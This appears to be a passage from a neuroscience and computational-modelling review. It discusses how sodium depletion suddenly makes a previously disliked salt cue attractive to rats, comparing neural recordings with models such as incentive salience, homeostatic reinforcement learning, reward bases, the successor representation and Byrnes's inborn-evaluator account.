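In *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009) used sounds, which a rat can't run up to and gnaw, as cues and recorded the firing of individual neurons in the ventral pallidum. One sound came before sugar solution, another before salt solution as strong as that in the lever experiment, and a third predicted nothing.

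In the rats' normal state, the neurons fired vigorously to the sound for sugar but not to the sound for salt. When the rats were depleted of salt for the first time, the neurons fired much more to the salt sound. They did so the first time it played, before the rats had tasted salt in the depleted state, when it is pleasant.

This is the best evidence from recordings that the brain can revalue a cue without the animal tasting the outcome again. The researchers recorded the same rats before and after depletion, so they could see the response to the salt sound change, which the Fos study could not show. Electrodes also detect firing as it happens, so the researchers could separate the response to the sound from anything the rat did later. The neurons had already responded to the sound for sugar, so their new response to the salt sound looks like a response to something good.

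A neuron that fires to a cue might respond to anything important, so its firing does not always mean that the cue has become attractive. The two studies are also not fully independent, because Berridge worked on both.

### Dopamine at the cue and at the taste

Dopamine measurements from another research group gave a different answer. In *Physiological state gates acquisition and expression of mesolimbic reward prediction signals*, Cone, Fortin and colleagues (2016) measured brief changes in dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of rats that received a strong salt solution after a cue. They tested whether depletion would change the response to the salt, the cue, or both.

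The dopamine response to the taste of salt changed as soon as the rats were depleted of sodium, even though they had never tasted salt in that state. Dopamine began to rise at the cue only after the rats had tasted salt many times while depleted. Once learned, this response to the cue depended on their bodily state and appeared when they needed sodium.

This matches the table's prediction for a learner that records its bodily state and so expects nothing from the lever during its first depletion. If the learner still expected something bad, dopamine should have dipped at the cue, but dopamine can't fall as far as it can rise, so a small dip would be easy to miss.

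Cone and colleagues' result may not contradict that of Tindell and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Neurons in the ventral pallidum receive signals from many sources, so they could respond to a newly attractive cue without a burst of dopamine in the accumbens. The Fos increase in the ventral tegmental area does not show that dopamine neurons became more active, because that region also contains neurons that do not release dopamine.

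Some evidence suggests that salt appetite doesn't need dopamine in the accumbens. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, temporarily silencing the accumbens with a drug reduced rats' appetite for salt, but blocking dopamine receptors there did not. However, the study measured how much the rats wanted salt that was available to drink, not how attractive they found a cue for salt.

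A more direct test would measure dopamine while rats see the salt lever during their first depletion. If the rats rushed to the lever but dopamine did not rise, the attraction could not come from a dopamine signal of the cue's new value. If dopamine did rise, researchers would need to find out how the cue or training differed in Cone and colleagues' experiment.

Dopamine responses to other cues also change with the body's needs. *Need selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses* cites several studies in which food cues triggered more dopamine release in hungry animals than in full ones, and water cues triggered more in thirsty animals.

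In *Mesolimbic Dopamine Encodes Prediction Errors in a State-Dependent Manner*, Papageorgiou, Baudonnat and colleagues (2016) let rats have their fill of either food or sugar solution, then measured dopamine as the rats chose between the two. Dopamine fell for whichever one the rats had just had, and after a meal of food it rose for the sugar solution. The pattern returned to normal when the rats were hungry again.

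Changes like these show that the brain's response to a cue can depend on the body's current state. They are weaker evidence about never-rewarded goals, because laboratory rats have already experienced both hunger and fullness.

### Mice that were thirsty, then short of salt

Most dopamine studies of salt have measured the response to its taste. In the most detailed recent example, *Flexible value coding in the mesolimbic dopamine system* (2025), Ozawa, Nakagawa and colleagues tested whether, in the same mouse, salt and water could each raise dopamine in one bodily state and lower it in another.

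The researchers gave the mice a fluorescent protein that brightened when their dopamine neurons were active, and measured the light through an optical fiber in the brain. The mice licked a spout to receive one drop at a time. The researchers first checked the method with sugar and quinine, which is bitter. Sugar increased the neurons' activity, while quinine briefly increased it and then lowered it below the starting level.

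They then restricted the mice's water, restricted their salt instead, and finally restricted their water again. The salt solutions were up to half as strong as the one in the lever experiment. The table shows the neurons' response to water and to strong salt solution:

| Restriction | Response to water | Response to strong salt |
|---|---|---|
| Water | Rise | Brief rise, then fall |
| Salt | Fall | Rise |
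| Water again | Rise | Brief rise, then fall |

The mice's licking changed in the same way. They kept licking for the liquid they needed and quickly stopped licking for salt when they were thirsty. A second set of recordings showed the same reversals in dopamine release in the core of the accumbens. The salt-restricted mice no longer licked more for salt when a drug blocked a sodium channel, so they seem to have relied on the taste of salt.

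These responses were to drinking, not to a cue. The published results average over many drops, so the mice had usually already tasted salt in their current state. The experiment therefore shows that the value of salt depends on the state of the body, and that dopamine responses change with that value in both directions. It does not test whether a mouse knows the value of salt before tasting it in that state.

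Even quinine and unwanted salt caused a brief rise in the dopamine signal before it fell, so a brief rise at a cue would not by itself show that an animal expected something good. Fos would not distinguish a lasting rise from one that quickly reversed. Ozawa and colleagues also cite an experiment in which stimulating dopamine neurons made salt-deprived mice consume less salt, which would be surprising if the signal simply made salt more attractive.

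Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026), in *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch*, followed the change in the other direction. They squirted salt solution into the mouths of sodium-depleted rats, and some rats eventually received about as much sodium as depletion normally removes. Their dopamine response and eager behavior dropped sharply only after that point, with dopamine dropping slightly earlier.

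The rats in this preprint were responding to the taste too, which they had already experienced many times while depleted. Their dopamine response still followed their remaining need, not just the pleasant tastes earlier in the session. This result does not distinguish between the learners in the worked example, because they share a reward function and differ in how they value the cue.

### Different computations can produce the same signal

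Suppose researchers found a burst of dopamine the first time a depleted rat saw the salt lever. They would know that the lever's value had changed before the rat tasted salt, but not how the brain had calculated the new value. The rat might have made a reward query, used an inborn estimate for the taste of salt, or had an inborn circuit that responds to the expectation of salt. It might also have transformed the lever's stored value according to its bodily state. Any of these could change the value from −1 to +1 and produce the same burst.

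The same problem arises with food. Langdon and colleagues describe an experiment in which rats repeatedly encountered two neutral cues, A and then B. The experimenters later paired B, but never A, with food. When the rats next encountered A, their dopamine neurons responded to it.

An ordinary temporal-difference learner would not respond to A. B had a value of 0 during the original pairings, so the error at A was 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and A gained no value. When B later gained value, A was absent, so A's value stayed at 0. A planner would respond, because it could predict that A leads to B and B leads to food.

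But planning is only one possible explanation. B might have reminded the rats of A during the food training, so that A gained some value then. Or A might have reminded them of B during the test, and the dopamine neurons might have responded to B's stored value.

Another experiment makes it less likely that A gained its value during the food training. When experimenters inactivated the rats' orbitofrontal cortex during the test, the rats stopped responding to A but still responded to B. If A already had a stored value, the rats should have been able to use it just as they used B's. The experiment does not rule out that A reminded them of B.

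That last explanation is harder to apply to salt. B's stored value was good because the rats had received food after it, but everything the rats in the lever experiment had stored about very salty water was bad. Being reminded of the salty water would not make the lever attractive unless something also changed the water's value.

A dopamine response may reflect something other than a reward's value. Langdon and colleagues cite recordings in which rats' dopamine neurons responded when a reward had an unexpected flavor, even though the rats liked it as much as the expected one. A response to a salt cue might therefore signal which taste is coming as well as how good it will be.

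A model can also fit the recordings without identifying the computation behind them. Ozawa and colleagues reproduced their results with a model in which reward is a reduction in bodily need. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to dopamine responses in sodium-depleted rats. Fitting responses to a taste does not show how a cue gains its value before the animal has tasted anything.

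Researchers can learn more by interfering with a brain region than by only recording from it. In *Optogenetic Inhibition of Ventral Pallidum Neurons Impairs Context-Driven Salt Seeking*, Chang, Smedley and colleagues (2017) used light to silence neurons in the ventral pallidum while salt-depleted rats explored a place where they had learned to expect salt, though none was there during the test. Silencing these neurons reduced the extra time that depleted rats normally spend in such a place, but had little effect on how much salt they drank once it was available.

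The ventral pallidum therefore seems to matter more for seeking salt in response to a cue than for drinking it. This makes Tindell and colleagues' recordings more convincing, because the neurons that respond to a salt cue are in a region that rats need in order to act on such cues. But the region might be calculating the cue's new value or passing on a value calculated elsewhere, and silencing it would have the same effect in both cases.

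## Computational models of the sudden change

The lever experiment provides a simple test for computational models of the sudden change. Before the injections, the salt lever is worth −1 to a rat, the sugar lever +1 and the control lever 0. On the first depleted trial, a successful model has to give the salt lever a positive value and leave the other two roughly unchanged. The five models in this section differ most in the source of this positive value.

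### Adjusting a learned value

The simplest proposal leaves learning as it is and lets the body adjust the result. In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, a factor called κ (kappa) represents the body's current state. It is always positive. It equals 1 if the body is in the same state as during training, rises above 1 when an appetite grows, and falls below 1 when the animal has had its fill. The model has two versions, which change a learned value V to

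κ × V  or  V + log κ

Suppose depletion sets κ to 5. Multiplying by κ changes the salt lever's value from −1 to −5, so the rat should avoid it even more than before, and no other positive multiplier would make the value positive. Adding the natural logarithm of κ, about 1.61, instead raises the value from −1 to +0.61. The researchers therefore multiply when a reward becomes stronger or weaker, as food does with hunger, and add when something bad becomes good.

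They could have allowed κ to be negative, but this would reverse the ranking of similar outcomes. Suppose that weak, medium and strong salt solutions are worth −0.2, −0.6 and −1. Multiplying these values by −1 makes the strongest solution the best. Adding 1.61 gives +1.41, +1.01 and +0.61, so the weakest is still the best. Sodium-depleted rats eat a larger share of their food from a salted dish when the food is lightly salted than when it is very salty, which fits the additive version better.

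Whether the value of a salt cue changes from negative to positive also depends on the size of κ. In the published simulation, training brings the cue's value to about −1.25. A κ of 2 leaves it negative, at −0.56, while a κ of 4 raises it to +0.13 and a κ of 5 to +0.36. The researchers chose these settings for illustration, so the model shows how a reversal could happen but does not predict that depletion will cause one.

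If κ applied to every cue, the control lever would rise to +1.61 and attract the rats more than the salt lever would. The researchers avoid this by giving each appetite its own κ, which acts mainly on the cues for its own reward. With κ at 5 for salt and 1 for everything else, the three levers are worth +0.61, +1 and 0, which matches the rats' behavior.

For this solution, the brain needs both a cached value and a memory of which lever goes with salt, so that it adjusts the right one. The model assumes such memories, since its input is a set of learned associations between cues and outcomes. The researchers list how each appetite finds its own cues as a problem for future models.

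An experiment with amphetamine, a drug that increases dopamine activity, supports the multiplying version. Rats learned that two cues in sequence came before sugar. Neurons in the ventral pallidum normally responded most to the first cue. After a dose of amphetamine, or a month after a series of large doses, they responded more to the second cue, starting with its first presentation after the drug.

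The model reproduces this because κ acts only on the next reward, not on the stored value of later events. If sugar is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.9 and κ is 2, the second cue's value rises from 1 to 2 while the first cue's stays at 0.9. This is good evidence that a change in the brain's state can raise a cue's value without new learning. But sugar was pleasant throughout, so the experiment does not show how a bad value could become good.

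### Reward as a return to balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, begin with the reward function itself. The body keeps quantities such as temperature, water and sodium close to a preferred level, called a set point. Keramati and Gutkin define the drive D as the distance of all these quantities from their set points, and reward as the amount by which an outcome reduces that distance:

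D = (Σ |set point − current level|ⁿ)^(1/m)

reward = D before the outcome − D after it

The sum is over the regulated quantities, and the constants n and m determine how quickly the drive grows. With n = 2 and m = 1, the drive for sodium alone is the square of its distance from the set point. Suppose a squirt of salt raises sodium by one unit. For a rat at its set point, the reward is 0² − 1² = −1, because the salt pushes its sodium too high. For a rat that is one unit short, the reward is 1² − 0² = +1.

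The same formula therefore makes salt bad in one bodily state and good in another. For a shortage of d units, the reward is d² − (1 − d)², which simplifies to 2d − 1. This is the straight line from the earlier example of a rat that had tasted salt during mild shortages. If reward worked this way, a learner would be right to assume a straight line.

Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, if the learner discounts future rewards, a policy that collects the most reward of this kind keeps the body closest to its set points over time. This gives a reason why evolution might have produced such a reward function.

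The formula changes the reward for tasting salt, but the salt lever's value comes only from what the rat has learned. In the main version of the model, the learner stores values for combinations of an external situation and an internal state. As Keramati and Gutkin point out, it has to experience an internal state to learn whether an action is rewarding in that state. It has no such experience on the first depleted trial, so all three levers have a value of 0. Salt would be rewarding straight away, but the learner would start to approach the salt lever only after tasting salt while depleted.

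In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, the agent avoids extreme states it has never experienced because every step towards them increases its drive, and this punishment turns it back early. It starts 30 units from its set point and can move one unit up or down at a time. In a million trials, it never goes more than 40 units away. The salt-cue rats, however, had received no rewards that could have similarly guided them towards the salt lever.

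Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version that plans. This learner predicts the taste that will follow an action, uses the taste to estimate how much the outcome will change its body, and enters that estimate and its current state into the formula. A rat one unit short of sodium predicts that the salt lever will bring a taste that signals one unit of sodium, so the lever has a value of +1 before the rat has tasted salt in this state. If the rat is also one unit short of energy and the sugar would supply it, the sugar lever has a value of +1 too. The control lever's value stays at 0.

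The planning version succeeds because it makes a reward query, and an experiment on thirst suggests that taste is a suitable input for that query. Thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not a key that delivered the same amount directly to their stomachs. The water in the stomach relieved their thirst, so the reward must have depended on sensing the water, and an animal can predict a sensation from a cue.

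The model's details fit the lever experiment less well. Keramati and Gutkin prefer values of m above 1, because one need then reduces the reward from satisfying another, as hunger reduces interest in sex. With n = 4 and m = 2, for example, a shortage of sodium lowers the reward for sugar from 1 to √2 − 1, or about 0.41. The planner would then predict that the rats lose some interest in the sugar lever, but they did not. However, the size of this effect depends on n and m, and the theory does not specify either value.

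A bigger problem is that the model underestimates how disgusting the salt was before depletion. One squirt contains much less sodium than a rat loses during depletion. If a squirt raised sodium by 0.01 units, the reward would be −0.0001 at the set point and 1 − 0.99² = +0.0199 during a shortage of one unit. The penalty before depletion should therefore have been only about a two-hundredth the size of the reward afterwards, yet some of the rats had pressed themselves against the far wall to get away from the salt's lever.

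Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus for very tasty food to explain why people keep eating it when they are full. A fixed penalty for very strong salt could also solve the problem. A penalty of 0.01 would make the squirt worth −0.0101 at the set point and +0.0099 during the shortage. But the penalty would have to be small enough for the body's need to outweigh it, and nothing in the formula explains why it should be that small.

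### One value for each type of reward

Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, found a way to change the lever's value immediately without planning. They divide reward into types, such as food, water and salt, and give each type a weight m that represents the current need for it. (This m has nothing to do with Keramati and Gutkin's constant.) The total reward is

r = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + …

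where r₁ is the amount of the first type, r₂ the amount of the second, and so on. The learner keeps a separate value for each type. It uses ordinary temporal-difference learning, as if that type were the only reward in the world:

Vᵢ(s) ← Vᵢ(s) + α [rᵢ + γVᵢ(s′) − Vᵢ(s)]

It combines these values only when it needs to evaluate a situation:

V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

Two steps and two types of reward are enough to show why this gives the right total. Suppose that the learner will receive a₁ of food and b₁ of water now, and a₂ of food and b₂ of water one step later. The total discounted reward is

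(m₁a₁ + m₂b₁) + γ(m₁a₂ + m₂b₂) = m₁(a₁ + γa₂) + m₂(b₁ + γb₂)

The bracketed terms on the right are the separate values for food and water. The same rearrangement works for any number of steps, and for averages over uncertain outcomes, as long as the weights stay constant over the period the values cover.

In the lever experiment, each pairing brings one unit of salt, so the salt lever's value for salt rises towards 1 even though the rat hates the taste. The weight, which is −1, represents the dislike. When the weight becomes positive, so does the lever's total value, and the rat does not need to relearn anything.

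Millidge and colleagues simulated 100 trials, each with a salt lever or a juice lever chosen at random, using a learning rate of 0.1. They set the weight for salt at −1 during training and 0.5 during depletion. The salt lever's value therefore changed from about −1 to about +0.5, while the juice lever's stayed near +1. An ordinary temporal-difference learner kept avoiding the salt lever. The simulation had no control lever, but the value of a lever that predicted neither salt nor juice would have stayed at 0.

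The researchers chose 0.5 because it matched the rats' behavior. The simulation shows that a new weight is enough to produce the change, but it does not explain why the weight becomes positive. Learning a separate value for each type of reward is not enough on its own. Millidge and colleagues describe an earlier model that also does this but applies the weights during learning. It would store a value of −1 × 1 = −1 for the salt lever, which would not change when the rat became depleted.

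### Where the weight might come from

Millidge and colleagues suggest that the weight for salt could be proportional to the difference between the body's set point for salt and its current salt level. Circuits in the hypothalamus, a brain region that monitors the body's needs, might calculate it from birth. A rat would then value salt during its first shortage without having learned to.

van Swieten and Bogacz (2020), in *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning*, had derived such a weight from a set-point model much like the homeostatic one. If m is the shortage and r is the amount an outcome supplies, the exact benefit in their model is

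mr − r²/2

For small amounts, the second term hardly matters, so they approximate the benefit as mr, the product of need and amount. This product is positive during a shortage and negative when the body has too much.

But the second term penalizes overshooting the set point. Without it, salt is worth 0 to a rat at its set point, when it should be disgusting. A weight of −1 would mean that the rats had far too much sodium throughout training. One remedy is to learn another value, for the square of the amount, and give it a constant weight of −½. With r = 1, the salt lever would then be worth −0.5 at the set point and +0.5 when the shortage is 1.

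The weights raise a further difficulty because they can also affect how fast an animal learns. Both research groups use a version in which need scales the prediction error, so that an animal learns little about outcomes it does not need. Each update then becomes

V ← V + αm²(r − V)

van Swieten and Bogacz used this rule to explain the dopamine recordings of Cone and colleagues, in which depleted rats' dopamine rose at a salt cue only after they had tasted salt many times in that state. They set m at 0.2 for rats with enough sodium and 2 for depleted rats. The squares are 0.04 and 4, so learning is initially 100 times faster during depletion. Rats that trained with enough sodium had learned almost nothing about the cue, so it could not excite them when they became depleted.

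The simulation of the lever experiment uses the same rule but gives rats with enough sodium a weight of −1. The square of −1 is 1, so these simulated rats learn quickly from a taste they dislike. If Cone and colleagues' rats had started with that weight, their dopamine should have risen at the cue as soon as they were depleted of sodium, but it did not.

The rule can therefore fit both experiments only if rats with enough sodium were almost indifferent to the salt in one and strongly disliked it in the other. This is possible because dislike depends on the strength and amount of the solution. Researchers could test this by measuring how much rats dislike a solution before training and using the result to predict whether the cue will work on their first day of depletion.

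A lamp that comes on before the salt lever would provide another test. With a discount factor of 0.9, the lamp's value for salt is 0.9, so a weight of 0.5 makes the lamp worth +0.45. Reward bases therefore predict that a newly depleted rat will find both the lamp and the lever attractive. But animals' responses to a cue they have learned about only through another cue tend to change less, which counts somewhat against the model.

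The separate values also depend on what the rat did during training. If a rat always turned left at a junction to avoid salt on the right, it never reached salt from there. The junction's value for salt is then 0, and multiplying it by a new weight still gives 0. The lever experiment avoids this problem because salt arrived whatever the rats did.

### Dopamine neurons in one monkey

If the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward, it also needs separate prediction errors. Millidge and colleagues therefore predicted that some dopamine neurons would respond more to one type of reward than to another. They found only one published dataset that tested this in individual neurons using cues for clearly different rewards.

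In that experiment, Lak and colleagues showed a monkey five pictures. Three predicted different amounts of juice and two predicted different amounts of banana. The reward arrived a second and a half after the picture. The monkey's earlier choices had shown that it liked the largest amount of juice best and the largest amount of banana second best. The researchers recorded 19 dopamine neurons.

If these neurons all encoded a single overall value, the ones that responded strongly to the picture for the most juice should also have responded strongly to the picture for the most banana. But across the 19 neurons, the correlation between the two responses was slightly negative. When Millidge and colleagues shuffled the trials with these two pictures 1,000 times, every shuffle gave a higher correlation. One neuron fired below its resting rate when the monkey saw the picture for the large piece of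 banana.

For seven of the 19 neurons, the effect of a reward's value on firing depended reliably on whether the reward was juice or banana. At the threshold the researchers used, chance would produce about one such neuron. A neuron's preference also tended to be similar in the first and second halves of the session. A statistical model based on the pictures fitted the data less well, which is evidence against the preferences being for particular pictures.

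Most neurons responded to a mixture of the two rewards, so the data do not support a strict division into juice neurons and banana neurons. The division seems clearer in fruit flies, where different dopamine neurons respond to sugar and to water.

Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is preliminary because it comes from only one monkey. It also concerns only how the brain might learn separate values. The monkey wanted both rewards throughout, so the recordings cannot show whether a new bodily need changes how the brain combines those values.

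To test whether neurons with mixed preferences can teach separate values, Millidge and colleagues built a network with ten simulated dopamine neurons that each responded to a random mixture of juice and banana. The network learned the right values for both. But on every training trial the researchers drew the need for each reward at random between 0 and 1, so the network was trained on a wide range of needs, none of them negative. Its success therefore does not show that it could handle a need absent from its training.

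The same researchers simulated the experiment by Papageorgiou and colleagues. On the first trial after rats had eaten their fill of one reward, dopamine rose less at the lever for that reward, before the lever delivered any. Reward bases reproduce this by lowering one weight. But these rats had been full before, so the salt-lever experiment is a stricter test.

### Storing expected states

Dayan proposed another way to separate predictions from rewards in 1993. His successor representation stores, for each situation s, how often the learner expects to be in every other situation s′ in the future, with later visits counting for less. If M(s, s′) is this expected number of visits and r(s′) is the reward in s′, then

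V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × r(s′)

The learner can learn M with a rule much like temporal-difference learning. Each time it moves from s to a next situation, it adjusts its expectations for s towards s itself plus its discounted expectations for the next situation. The rule doesn't use rewards, so the learner learns as much about what follows the salt lever as about what follows the sugar lever.

If we ignore the discount for delay, the salt lever's list contains a 1 for the taste of salt and a 0 for the taste of sugar. The rewards for these tastes are −1 and +1, so the lever's value is 1 × (−1) + 0 × 1 = −1. If the reward for salt became +1, the lever's value would immediately become +1 using the same list, and the values of the other two levers would not change.

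Because the successor representation stores predictions separately from rewards, it can easily use a new reward, but it does not determine what that reward is. If the learner estimates rewards from experience, the entry for salt stays at −1 until the learner tastes salt again, so it keeps avoiding the lever. A formula like Keramati and Gutkin's could supply the +1, but it would have to evaluate salt before the rat tasted it again.

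Millidge and colleagues show that reward bases are a compressed form of this representation. If r is the sum of m₁r₁, m₂r₂ and so on, then Mr is the sum of m₁Mr₁, m₂Mr₂ and so on. A learner with reward bases stores only the products Mr₁, Mr₂ and so on, and does not need M itself.

In a simulated room of 36 squares with three types of object, reward bases required only 108 numbers (36 × 3), while the successor representation required 1,296 (36 × 36). The researchers made one object valuable at a time, then switched to another. Both methods adapted quickly and collected about the same reward. Ordinary temporal-difference learning did worse because it had to learn new values after every switch.

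The successor representation requires extra storage, but it can handle any change in rewards. Suppose a rat has drunk salt in two places and one of them becomes dangerous. A rat with a single value for salt could not represent this difference by changing its weight for salt, whereas the successor representation keeps the two places separate.

Both methods can go wrong when the world changes rather than the body. A rat could first learn that a lamp comes before the salt lever, and later see the lever many times without the lamp or any salt. If the experimenter then depletes the rat of sodium and turns on the lamp, a learner with either kind of stored prediction will still expect salt and find the lamp attractive. A planner will lose interest, because it will work out that the lamp leads to the lever and that the lever no longer leads to salt. This experiment could show whether rats work out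 the consequences of a cue one step at a time.

### Planning from a cue

Dayan and Berridge argue that the rats did plan in this sense. On their account, the cue brings a particular outcome to mind, and the brain then evaluates that outcome given the body's current state. They cite Holland (1990) as evidence that cues can bring particular outcomes to mind. If an animal learns that a cue predicts a food and later becomes ill after the cue alone, it can develop an aversion to the food. The animal could not work out which food to avoid from a stored number for the cue.

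The salt lever predicts salt with probability 1, and salt has some value x during depletion, so the lever is worth 1 × x. The rats could not get x from memory, so Dayan and Berridge say that a new leaf would have had "somehow to bud", unless a rule for generalising or an instruction had provided it in advance. Their account explains why the rats' response was specific to salt, since only the salt lever leads to x, but it does not explain why x is positive.

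*A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* gives a reason to doubt that rats plan in such cases. When a cue for sugar appears, rats press more on a lever that used to bring sugar, and this extra pressing fades when the cue goes away. The response of neurons in the ventral pallidum usually fades within a second. According to the paper, a planner that has worked out that a goal is valuable should keep pursuing it, because the animal's need has not changed.

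The fading is weak evidence against the kind of planning Dayan and Berridge have in mind. If the cue starts the calculation, a planner could work out the value each time the cue appears and do nothing in between. The fading is stronger evidence against a planner that forms a lasting intention to get the outcome.

Millidge and colleagues object instead that planning is unnecessary. Their learner stores only how much salt to expect and never represents the step from the lever to the taste, yet it still changes its behavior at once. So the rats' sudden approach does not by itself prove that they plan, though Millidge and colleagues do not deny that mammals plan.

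### What each model adds to ordinary learning

The table compares the models on the first depleted trial, before the rat has tasted salt in its new state. It uses a κ of 5 for salt cues, a shortage of one unit for the homeostatic models (with n = 2 and m = 1), and the published weight of 0.5 for reward bases.

| Model | Salt lever | Sugar lever | Control lever | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
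| Gain model, adding log κ | +0.61 | +1 | 0 | An adjustment for salt appetite and a memory of which cues go with salt |
| Homeostatic, values learned from experience | 0 | 0 | 0 | A reward formula that includes the body's needs, used only when an outcome arrives |
| Homeostatic, with planning | +1 | +1 | 0 | The same formula, applied to a predicted taste |
| Reward bases | +0.5 | +1 | 0 | A separate prediction of salt and a weight that becomes positive during depletion |
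| Successor representation, rewards learned from experience | −1 | +1 | 0 | Predictions of future states, stored apart from their rewards |
| Dayan and Berridge's planner | x | +1 | 0 | A prediction of the particular outcome and an unspecified way to value it in a new state |

All the models that make the salt lever attractive keep the expectation of salt separate from how unpleasant it was. They also include a rule, not learned from the rat's own rewards, for what salt is worth during a shortage. In the gain model and the reward-bases simulation, the researchers chose a number that made this value positive. The homeostatic planner derives the value's sign from the set point, so it also predicts how rats will respond to milder shortages. With the settings used here, the lever should still repel a rat that is less than half a squirt short of sodium and attract one with a larger deficit.

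## An inborn evaluator that reads learned predictions

A rat can be born with a rule that salt is good during a shortage, but it has to learn which lever leads to salt. No gene can specify where in its brain that memory will be stored. Since 2020, Byrnes has been trying to explain how the inborn rule and the learned link could work together.

He divides the brain into a part that learns a model of the world from scratch, mainly the neocortex, and a part beneath it whose rules are inborn. A predictor connects the two. For salt, it works in four steps:

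1. When salt touches the rat's tongue, the taste signal goes to the predictor as well as to the inborn circuits.
2. The predictor also receives signals from many neurons in the learned model. It strengthens its connections to those that tend to be active just before the taste, such as neurons that respond to the salt lever.
3. Many of the same neurons become active when the rat expects, remembers or imagines salt, so the predictor responds then too.
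4. An inborn circuit, the evaluator, combines the predictor's output with the body's sodium level and issues a reward or a punishment.

The predictor learns only that a taste is coming, so disgusting squirts train it as well as pleasant ones would. With a step size of 0.1, fifty pairings bring its response to the salt lever to about 0.995. Suppose the evaluator multiplies this response by −1 when the rat has enough sodium and by +1 when it doesn't. When the rat runs short of sodium, the salt lever's effect then changes from −0.995 to +0.995 without any new learning. The control lever's effect stays at 0. A separate predictor for sweetness, whose output the evaluator always treats as good, keeps the sugar lever attractive.

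### How this differs from a reward query

In Byrnes's mechanism, the evaluator responds continuously to whatever the predictors send it, and its response is a real reward that affects what the rat does next. The planner does not submit an outcome for scoring, as it would in a reward query.

The evaluator also has a much narrower input than the rules in AlphaZero, which can score any finished position. It receives only a list of predicted bodily signals, such as salt, pain or warmth. Two imagined outcomes that produce the same list earn the same reward, however different they are otherwise. This avoids Byrnes's objections to queries, since the brain does not have to run its whole reward system on an imagined case or translate a complicated memory into a form that system can use.

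The two mechanisms are still closer than he suggests. In both, an inborn rule receives a predicted outcome and the body's current state before the animal has tasted anything. A planner that compared the evaluator's responses to several ideas would in effect be querying it, though only about outcomes the planner had a predictor for.

### Where the salt signal might come from

Byrnes considered three sources for the signal that the rat is thinking of salt. His earliest idea was that the signal comes from a prediction of the salt taste, which must exist somewhere in the neocortex because the neocortex constantly predicts its own inputs. The genome could specify one connection from the taste buds to a fixed spot in the cortex and another leading out from the same spot. But he had found no independent evidence for this arrangement, and the cortex's outputs did not seem to carry such predictions,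 and by 2022 he was more firmly against the idea.

He next imagined that the inborn part of the brain rewards the cortex for signaling what the rat is thinking about. The cortex would have an output line for salt and would be rewarded for using it whenever the rat tasted salt. It would then also use the line when the rat only imagined salt. This would take time to learn. The cortex could also learn to send the signal whenever the body was short of sodium, because during a shortage the signal earns a reward whether or not the rat is thinking about salt.

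He favored the separate predictor described above, which uses supervised learning. It compares each prediction with the correct answer, in this case the signal from the taste buds. He expected it to learn quickly and reliably, and it seemed to match what he had read about the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotional learning.

In his 2022 review of the post, Byrnes gave the example of salivating, which nobody can do just by deciding to. Vividly imagining a salty cracker works a little, and getting a real one works better. Whenever imagination produces saliva and no cracker follows, the predictor is corrected and becomes less responsive to imagination alone. But he allowed that the planning system might still get around these corrections in the long run. Cheating is therefore a problem for the idea he favored too, and he no longer thought it a compelling reason to reject the reporting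 idea.

He has also changed where he places the predictor, first putting it in the amygdala, then in the medial prefrontal cortex and ventral striatum, and then in a loop through the anterior insula, a region that processes taste and signals from the body. The mechanism would work in any of these places, but the changes make it harder to test by disabling one region.

### Reward for a change in expectation

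The 2020 post originally described the thought of salt as rewarding in itself. Commenters pointed out that this could not be right, because a rat short of sodium could then sit still and enjoy imagining salt. Byrnes corrected the post so that the reward depends on the change in how strongly the rat expects salt. If e is the strength of the expectation, from 0 to 1, then

reward = e now − e a moment ago

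Suppose a real taste of salt is worth 1 during a shortage. The table compares the corrected rule with the original, which gives a reward of 1 for each second of full expectation.

| What the rat does | Reward for expecting salt | Reward for a change in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Imagines salt for ten seconds, then stops | 10 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Expects salt for two seconds, then tastes it | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 |

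The original rule rewards daydreaming more than eating. With the correction, rises and falls in e cancel, and only the real taste leaves a net gain. If a vague idea of salt raised e to 0.2 and a definite plan then raised it to 0.9, the rat would receive rewards of 0.2 and 0.7. It would lose 0.9 if it gave up, so it would have a reason to keep going. Byrnes noted that this resembles potential-based reward shaping, in which engineers add temporary rewards that guide a learner without changing which behavior is best overall.

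Byrnes argued that a rat can't keep the first +1 by never letting its expectation drop, because animals can't expect whatever they like. Someone who has heard a door handle click every time they opened the door can't help expecting the click, and past disappointments weaken a hopeful thought in the same way.

Another commenter, adamShimi, objected that rewarding the thought of salt does not tell the rat how to get any. The correction only partly resolves this, because it strengthens a promising idea once the rat has had it, but something else has to produce the idea. The lever experiment did not depend on the rats finding a way to get salt, because during training the salt had arrived whatever they did.

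Byrnes acknowledged in 2022 that explaining the lever experiment probably does not require this correction, only a burst of motivation when the lever appears. The correction matters more when an animal chooses between ideas it came up with itself, as a person does when deciding what to have for dinner.

### Two routes to revaluation

The 2024 version of the theory has hundreds of predictors, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors. He places them mostly in the extended striatum, a group of regions that includes the nucleus accumbens and part of the amygdala. One of them predicts valence, his term for the signal that determines whether the brain keeps a thought and acts on it or drops it. He guesses that this predictor takes up about a fifth of the extended striatum in rodents. The others predict particular bodily reactions, such as salivating or feeling sick, and each takes up a tiny fraction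 of one percent. In this version, the inborn part of the brain is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem.

A change in the body can alter behavior by two routes. The first is through the valence predictor, which works much like a learned value and has bodily sensations among its inputs. A rat that has drunk sugar water while thirsty learns that thirst and sugar water together are good. If it later gets thirsty and thinks of pressing a lever for sugar water, the valence predictor responds strongly and the rat presses. This route depends on past reward, so it requires either incentive learning or an experience similar enough to generalize from.

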